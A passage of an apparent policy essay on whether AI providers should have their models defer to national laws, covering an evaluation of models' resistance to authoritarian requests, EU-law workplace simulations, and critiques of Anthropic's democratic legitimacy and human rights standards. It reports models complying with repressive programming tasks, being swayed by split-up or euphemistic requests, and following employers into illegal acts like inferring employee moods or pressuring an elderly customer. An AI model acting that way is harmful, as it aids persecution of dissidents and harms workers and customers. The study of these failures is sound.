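Relying on a model's judgement is reasonable only if the model notices when someone is asking it to help with repression. *The Dictatorship Eval* tested this in March 2026 with 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. The offenders in the scenarios included companies as well as states. Each scenario had six versions, ranging from a blunt request to an ordinary programming task inside software with an authoritarian purpose. AI judges scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as resistance.

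When the request was direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the time. Grok 4 complied with about half the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a facial recognition system to find protest organisers. Grok 4 agreed to design a court reform that would end judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts.

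Spreading the request over several messages made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4, but Grok resisted far less often and DeepSeek complied every time. Euphemisms made all the models somewhat more compliant.

In the programming version, all five models complied almost every time, even though the surrounding code made the software's purpose fairly obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of the company. In one case, Claude refused to improve software for finding dissidents and disrupting their activities.

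These results are limited because AI models did the scoring, and nobody had yet checked a sample of it against human ratings. The tested models also had no instructions from an employer, which a working agent would have, and newer models may do better. The failure on code still matters a great deal for agents, because they spend most of their time on small tasks within larger systems. The Hong Kong tax letter poses a similar problem.

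A country score wouldn't show what the code is for either, but a low score could be a reason to check more closely, as it could with a police demand. An agent that knew it was working for a ministry in a country without independent courts could read the surrounding files before fixing the bug.

Models also have trouble following good laws. In simulated jobs under European Union law, leading models often do what an employer asks even when it is illegal. For example, they infer employees' moods from their messages, which the EU forbids in most workplaces, or press a worried elderly customer to buy an upgrade. These simulations put models under heavy pressure and include no reminders to obey the law, so they exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Even so, the results show a problem with any threshold rule. Most EU countries would pass Rules W and F, but telling an agent to defer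 to their laws achieves little if the agent doesn't notice that a law applies.

*Blind Refusal* seems to show the opposite: models mostly refuse to help people get around rules, even bad ones. One explanation that fits both results is that models tend to respect whichever authority the conversation mentions, so they uphold a rule when a user complains about it and follow an employer when nobody brings up the rule. If so, a provider can't assume that its models have a settled attitude to law that it could switch on or off based on a country's score.

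### Who gave the company this role?

Abiri (2026) objects in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic has no democratic authority to decide what Claude should value. People use Claude in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco wrote its principles. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, praises Anthropic for publishing the principles but argues that doing so gives the people they affect no say in them.

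Abiri also criticises the 2026 document for making no use of Anthropic's experience in consulting the public. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population, to propose principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly 50%. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

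The experiment is good evidence that public input is practical and changes the result, but it is less helpful when a company has to judge foreign governments. A representative sample of Americans has no more authority over Indian law than Anthropic does. A worldwide survey would be fairer, but in the countries where the answer matters most, people couldn't answer honestly about their own government.

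*The Dictatorship Eval* presents a related objection, that private companies shouldn't overrule elected governments and the legal systems that already govern people's conduct. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of government involved. It is serious when a model second-guesses a court order in India or the United States, but it has much less force in Turkmenistan, where voters never had a chance to choose the government.

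Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, focus on Anthropic's lack of separate powers. In a constitutional state, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, but Anthropic does all three with Claude's rules and can revise them when it likes. Klaassen and Schroeder ask what recourse a newsroom would have if it built its work around Claude and Anthropic then changed the rules. As a warning, they cite Anthropic's decision to weaken an earlier safety commitment under competitive pressure.

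The provider would still have this power under a threshold rule, because it could change the threshold or switch to another index, but the newspaper could see the change. If the provider altered its model's judgement through training, the newspaper might not find out until the agent refused a request it used to accept, or handed over something it used to protect.

The provider's commercial and national interests are also reasons for distrust. Askell and Carlsmith describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission. Abiri, like Klaassen and Schroeder, points out that the published principles don't necessarily govern the versions of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the US military, although Anthropic risked a damaging dispute with the government to keep two limits on military use. Foreign officials will find it hard to accept a legitimacy test as neutral if the provider's home government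 can buy models under different terms.

Much of the harm from a bad ranking would fall on ordinary people. A Belarusian journalist can't buy access to any of the three companies' models, while the Belarusian state can use Chinese models or ones it downloads for free. A rule on deference would be less drastic than exclusion, but a government might still retaliate by restricting the agents, fining the company or prosecuting its local staff. If the company then left the country, most of its local employees and customers would have to stay.

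### The case for letting companies judge

Declining to rank states is also a choice, and AI companies' current lists of supported countries already rank them, with few reasons given. An Ethiopian newspaper that looks up why it can't use Claude will find that Anthropic restricts some regions because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", with no mention of Ethiopia. If Anthropic had relied on an index, the newspaper could at least dispute Ethiopia's score.

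This is a good argument for explaining the lists, but it doesn't show that a company may also tell its agents which laws to defer to. Businesses often decline to operate in a country, which mainly affects their own potential customers. A company needs stronger authority to have an agent disregard a law, because that affects people who never dealt with the company, such as a lender who relies on an accurate business registry.

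Refusing to take part requires much less standing than judging a country's legal system. Askell and Carlsmith note that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. They want the model to see itself as one of those many hands and to refuse, like a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. The soldier doesn't need a mandate, because he is only deciding what he will do. A provider could likewise keep its agents from helping to persecute a source without claiming any right to judge the country's laws.

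The comparison weakens as AI companies grow. Soldiers decide separately, so an order fails only if many people independently find it wrong, and a few mistaken refusals do little damage. One company trains every copy of its model, so they will tend to comply or refuse together. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. At that scale, a refusal has much the same effect as a regulation, so it is reasonable to expect some outside control over it.

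A provider can still rely on the soldier's argument in the narrowest cases, where the agent would directly help punish someone for speech or peaceful politics. The argument does not support Rule F or Rule V, under which agents would also stop giving weight to building codes and disclosure rules in more than a hundred countries.

### Human rights law as the standard

A company that lacks the authority to set the standard itself could adopt one that governments have already accepted. Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, in *Examining Constitutional AI*, recommend the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They want Anthropic to commit explicitly to respecting human rights, because words such as "ethical" and "helpful" can justify very different behaviour. They also want users to have a way to seek redress.

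Under the Guiding Principles, a company should obey local law, but where that law conflicts with international human rights, it should look for ways to honour those rights as far as it can. This standard applies in every country, so a provider doesn't have to decide which governments are good enough. It also answers part of Abiri's objection, since states negotiated the rights and the company didn't write them.

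It could also protect people in countries that do well on every index. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the journalist William Goodwin's freedom of expression when English courts ordered him to reveal a source. The English judges were independent and Goodwin had been able to appeal, so all three threshold rules would probably have favoured compliance.

However, human rights law is less precise than a score. It lets governments restrict expression by law when necessary for purposes such as national security, and repressive governments routinely claim that their restrictions are necessary. Independent courts remain the best evidence that anyone has tested such a claim, so a provider that adopted human rights law would still need information about countries.

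Skeadas and colleagues emphasise the process for this reason. They point to Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that hears users' appeals against Meta's content decisions and makes recommendations that Meta must answer publicly. They know of no equivalent at Anthropic. A similar body for AI agents could decide in advance how agents should handle demands for journalists' sources in a particular country. It could use the indices as part of its evidence and hear objections from governments and newspapers.

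Its rulings would have to come before the agent acts, since disclosing a name, unlike removing a post, is irreversible.
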